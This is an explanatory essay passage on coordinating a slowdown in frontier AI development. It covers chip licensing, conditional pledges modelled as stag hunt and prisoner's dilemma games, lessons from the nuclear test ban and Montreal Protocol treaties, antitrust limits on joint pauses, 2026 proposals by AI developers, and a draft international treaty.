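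The problem would shrink as new chips replaced old ones, but perhaps not fast enough. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would make up only a sixteenth of the total after four years. But they would be as powerful as before, and better training methods would let their owners build more capable models with them. A rule meant to control whoever is furthest ahead could still work, but one meant to prevent anyone from ever reaching a particular level of danger probably could not.

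### Who sets the rules

Whoever controls the licences could also use them for purposes unrelated to safety. A government could disable a foreign rival's chips during a trade dispute, or a domestic critic's before an election. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, more serious than the engineering problems, because many countries will refuse to depend on chips that another state can switch off. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce the danger, but nobody has designed this arrangement in detail.

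Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose guaranteeing every owner a minimum level of use, such as running small clusters or approved models, that no authority could withdraw. This would protect hospitals and small businesses from the effects of a licence dispute. But any loophole in the guarantee would be very hard to close later, because owners could refuse the update that closed it.

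A commitment that the owner chooses avoids most of this danger, because no outside authority needs power over the chips. But the developer can choose a limit it never expects to reach, and it will hesitate to accept a strict one while its rivals are free to continue.

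## Pledges that bind only when rivals join

A developer could commit to a strict limit on its chips, keep to it for years and barely reduce the danger, because its rivals would carry on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that might design their own successors, makes this point about Anthropic itself. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the essay's conclusion that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

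A delay by one company may also have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect.

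Asking everyone to stop at once has not worked either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have made the same pledge. It is meant to give each party confidence that it won't be bound alone. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work the same way, charging backers only if their combined pledges reach the project's target.

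### Two games

Whether such a pledge is enough depends on what a developer could gain by continuing after its rival stops. Suppose two developers each get 4 if both stop and 2 if both continue, and one that stops alone gets 0.

| What they do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both continue | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one stops | 0 for the one that stops, 3 for the other | 0 for the one that stops, 5 for the other |

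The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may be tempted away by a passing hare. Each developer in this game prefers to stop if the other does, since 4 is better than 3. If the other stops with probability p, stopping has an expected value of 4p and continuing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), so stopping is better only when p is above two-thirds. Two developers who prefer that both stop will therefore keep racing if each thinks the other has a 60 per cent chance of stopping.

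A conditional pledge solves this problem without putting a signer at risk. If only one developer signs, the pledge binds nobody and each gets 2, as they would have without it. If both sign, both stop and each gets 4, and neither can gain by cheating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a higher payoff by continuing, whether the other developer stops (5 instead of 4) or continues (2 instead of 0). Both would still sign a conditional pledge that they expected to hold, because each gets 4 if both stop and only 2 if both continue. But each could then gain 1 by secretly breaking the pledge, so it also needs verification and a penalty. As with a forfeited deposit, the penalty has to be larger when detection is uncertain. With an even chance of detection, it must be above 2 to outweigh the gain of 1.

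Sometimes the prospect of the other developer returning to work is enough to deter cheating. Suppose a cheat gets 5 until its rival notices, and both get 2 from then on. If the rival notices after a fraction x of the period, cheating is worth 5x + 2(1 − x), which is less than the 4 from keeping the pledge as long as x is below two-thirds. Even fairly slow detection would then deter both developers. But this assumes that the honest developer can catch up. If AI models help to build better models, a few months of secret work could produce a lead that keeps growing after the rival discovers the work.

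### Which game are AI developers in?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the comparison in its title by saying that any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. But a developer that stops alone would lose out in a stag hunt too. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a developer would rather race ahead than stop even if it knew that everyone else had stopped. Felstead cites a paper by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which comes closer to this claim. It describes a situation in which all developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

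Felstead's own account of the 2023 letter, in which developers lacked confidence in one another, fits a stag hunt equally well. Amodei's view seems to depend on how much developers or states would have to give up. He opposes a full halt partly because authoritarian states might continue. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, a country would gain less by cheating on a speed limit than on a full halt, and a speed limit would be easier to enforce.

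The answer can also depend on how dangerous the work is. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between two teams for a large prize. A careful team pays for safety measures and moves at speed 1. A careless team moves at a higher speed s, but with probability r a disaster destroys everything it has won. If the costs and small gains along the way are ignored, and each of two careful teams earns 1, their formulas give:

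- about 0 for a careful team facing a careless one
- 2s(1 − r) for a careless team facing a careful one
- s(1 − r) for each of two careless teams

Han and colleagues mostly set s at 1.5. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a careless team then earns 1.5 against a careful one, and two careless teams earn 0.75 each, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above two-thirds it becomes a stag hunt, because a team no longer gains by being careless when its rival is careful. At 70 per cent, for example, the payoffs fall to 0.9 and 0.45. Two companies with the same ambitions but different estimates of the danger could therefore disagree about whether a simple conditional pledge would be enough.

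Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be careful. If a team broke its promise, either its partner or an outside institution could punish it by slowing it down, though a partner that did this also lost some of its own speed. The researchers simulated 100 teams that tended to copy whichever strategies were earning the most.

When the risk was low, careless teams that had promised nothing did best. In the lower part of the range of risk where both teams would do better if both were careful, but each was tempted to be careless, the most successful strategy was a form of assurance contract. Teams using it offered to commit, then were careful if their partner also committed and careless if it didn't. They punished partners who broke their commitment. Some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher equally. Results were broadly similar when an institution did the punishing.

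The model supports voluntary pledges with penalties for breaking them, but its measure of the common good leaves out the public, because a disaster in the model harms only the careless team that caused it. With s at 1.5, careless development counts as the best outcome at any risk of disaster up to one in three, which few people living near the laboratory would accept. The result also depends on the assumption that a team can see when its partner has cheated and can slow that partner down.

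### How many have to join

An assurance contract among more than two parties must specify how many have to join before it binds anyone. Two treaties show how much this threshold matters.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since September 1996, but it will enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final negotiations. This requirement was meant to avoid binding some nuclear states while others remained free to test. It also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty out of force, including India, which objected to being on the list. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified.

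A unanimity rule is hard to satisfy even when nearly everyone is willing. If each of 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10 per cent.

The treaty has still done some good. More than 170 states have ratified it, and its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests. The treaty may also have made testing more embarrassing, although the United States has refrained from testing since 1992 at least as much because it lost little by stopping.

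The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, provided that the ratifying states accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. It named no state whose ratification was essential. It took effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after it opened for signature, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

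The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later stopped selling to them, so membership became more valuable as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions were central to the protocol's success. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money for substitutes.

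AI developers could copy the Montreal threshold with a pledge that takes effect once companies with, say, 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier training have signed. Members could refuse to sell chips or cloud services to non-members. Ozone damage adds up, so cutting two-thirds of the chemicals removed much of the harm even while some countries stayed out. But a single uncontrolled AI model might cause a catastrophe, and a company with the remaining 10 per cent of that computing power could eventually train one.

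A high membership threshold gives each large developer a veto, while a low one leaves a dangerous rival outside. One compromise would be to bind a modest number of members for six months, after which the pledge would lapse unless certain named rivals had joined. This would limit the members' potential losses, and holdouts would know that refusing to join would restart the race.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

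OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

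A developer that gave up the race would find losing less painful if it could share in the winner's success. Stopping alone might then be worth 3 instead of 0, making it better than continuing against a rival that kept going. Such an arrangement is not an assurance contract, because it does not require the rival to stop. The work would go on, but the leading project would have less reason to rush.

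OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to building AGI to trigger its promise of help, and nobody outside the company has a clear right to enforce the charter. Few chief executives would want to announce that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. By 2026 Anthropic was at least a plausible candidate for its help, but the two companies were still competing for customers and staff.

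### Coordinated pausing and competition law

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and the other developers, once told, would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once somebody had investigated the danger and the models met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme comes in four versions, which carry very different risks under American competition law. The assessments below follow Felstead's analysis.

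| Version | Why a developer would pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised its competitors to do so | High, because it limits what competitors produce |
| Shared auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that tests every member's models | Lower, though one company's failed test still stops another's work |
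| Legal requirement | A statute orders it to | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. If a court put a joint pause in that category, the companies could not defend it by showing that pausing was safer.

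A safety argument might fail even if a court were willing to weigh it. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the proven loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

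The same steps that make a pledge credible also make it look like a cartel. To solve the prisoner's dilemma, developers must write down their duties, check on one another and punish anyone who defects. Each step would help a plaintiff prove that they had made an agreement.

Legal suspicion of such agreements is reasonable. Companies spending vast sums on training might welcome an excuse to spend less while still selling their current models, and a pause that also applied to newcomers would make it harder for them to catch up. Felstead therefore opposes a general exemption and favours a narrow one with conditions. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could use it to say when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be clearer,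 though Felstead thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term.

AI executives have described this obstacle differently. In his September essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. Both can be right, because a company may slow down on its own but takes on legal risk if it promises competitors that it will, as an assurance contract requires.

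### What developers offered in 2026

Anthropic's June essay contains the closest statement to a conditional pledge by a leading developer. Anthropic wrote that if systems existed to check compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. These terms closely match the trigger, release rule and holder of a stopping device.

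However, "We expect that we would" is a forecast, and rivals had no agreement to sign. Anthropic had by then dropped its implied promise to pause alone, and the statement did not restore any commitment to pause if others refused. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering only days earlier. The timing could suggest that the company wanted publicity, although raising the prospect of a pause is an unlikely way to attract investors.

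Employees of several developers made a joint appeal in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and Fortune (2026) quotes their claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The letter did not commit the companies or the signatories to stopping, but it made it harder for a chief executive to claim that only outsiders wanted a slowdown.

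On 22 November Pachocki proposed more specifically that developers agree on limits none of them would cross until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model gives probability qᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i. Over N tokens, its log-perplexity is

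L = −(1/N) Σ log qᵢ

so a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI measured about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and 0.91 for GPT-4, using a fixed sample of its own computer code. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or around 50 per cent. That range is a forecast, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out, and not the limit he wants developers to adopt.

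A numerical trigger is attractive because companies can argue less about a number than about whether a model is dangerous. But OpenAI's figures come from private code, and other developers use different training and test data. Pachocki also acknowledges that extended reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer at the limit could invest in that instead. A developer could also hide its progress by leaving code out of its training data. Its model would then score badly on a test made of code but could still be dangerous at something else. An outside body with secret tests on many subjects would make such evasion harder.

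Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might apply, Business Standard reported. Altman endorsed the idea, but neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing, according to The Vanguard USA. The proposed assurance contract therefore still lacked terms and other signatories. OpenAI did take one step without waiting for its rivals when it published its perplexity figures, which gave them some indication of how far ahead it was.

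Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later argued for common standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement described in 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*. They proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, and a rule requiring developers to confirm that reliable safeguards exist before moving to each new level. Delo.ua's *Творець ChatGPT закликав сповільнити розвиток штучного інтелекту* reports that the rule is partly meant to stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it would be better never to build superintelligence than to lose control of it, but they didn't say what OpenAI would do if its rivals refused the common standards.

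### Proposals for a halt between states

States have no court above them that can reliably enforce a pledge, so a halt between them depends even more on verification. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that advocates halting the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, summarises the main provisions:

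- States would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing.
- They would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips.
- They would restrict research that could undermine the limit, such as ways to train powerful models with less computing.
- Each state would let others verify that it was complying.

People could go on using existing models. The plan relies on hardware monitoring that engineers have only partly developed, and a state might refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres even if it was hiding nothing there.

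*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how a state could reassure others that it is holding back. Barnett mentions that, as a crude last resort, the state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would be convincing only for the chips the inspectors saw, and the state would lose all ordinary use of its hardware. Inspectors could also regularly interview leading researchers, since a secret programme would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed.

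Barnett's main warning is that governments may lose the ability to impose such a halt before they decide they want one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot easily prove that every copy is gone, because the largest open models are about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

Better training methods also reduce the hardware needed to build a model of a given ability, so inspectors must be able to find smaller amounts of it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. At the fast end, it would need about 28 in two years. Barnett recommends acting early because the estimates vary too widely for anyone to say when the opportunity will close.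 He works for the institute that drafted the treaty. Readers who consider the danger remote will give less weight to preserving the option.

The nuclear test ban could wait decades for its missing ratifications because its monitoring network grew in the meantime. An AI treaty that waited that long might no longer be verifiable by the time it came into force. Governments that expected a ban might also use the delay to stockpile chips.

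### Pause first, or wait for China?

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland replied the next day that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland argued, American developers should resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

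Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He is also less impressed by Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which his group estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The group estimates that Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that neither rule would provide the years he thinks are needed.

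In a stag hunt, a country that visibly stops gives its rival a good reason to stop too, because the rival then gets 4 instead of 3, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the rival gets 5 by racing ahead. A pause without an agreement therefore makes most sense if China also regards the race as dangerous, or if the pause might persuade it to.

A short pause can test whether China will join, with only a limited loss if it refuses. Suppose the United States stops for a tenth of the period and then resumes unless China has joined. If China joins, the United States gets nothing for the first tenth and nine-tenths of 4 after that, for a total of 3.6, compared with 2 from racing throughout. If China refuses, the United States gets nine-tenths of 2, or 1.8. The trial is worth making if the chance of China joining is above about 11 per cent.

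Amodei could object that the lost ground might not be recoverable. If a refusal by China set the United States back by 1 instead of 0.2, the necessary chance would rise to about 38 per cent. Lifland could answer that a country with a lead of several months can pause for a few weeks and stay ahead if it resumes in time. The pause would also have to be long enough for China to check that it was real and decide how to respond.

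In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help the two governments avoid a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it commits neither country to slow down.
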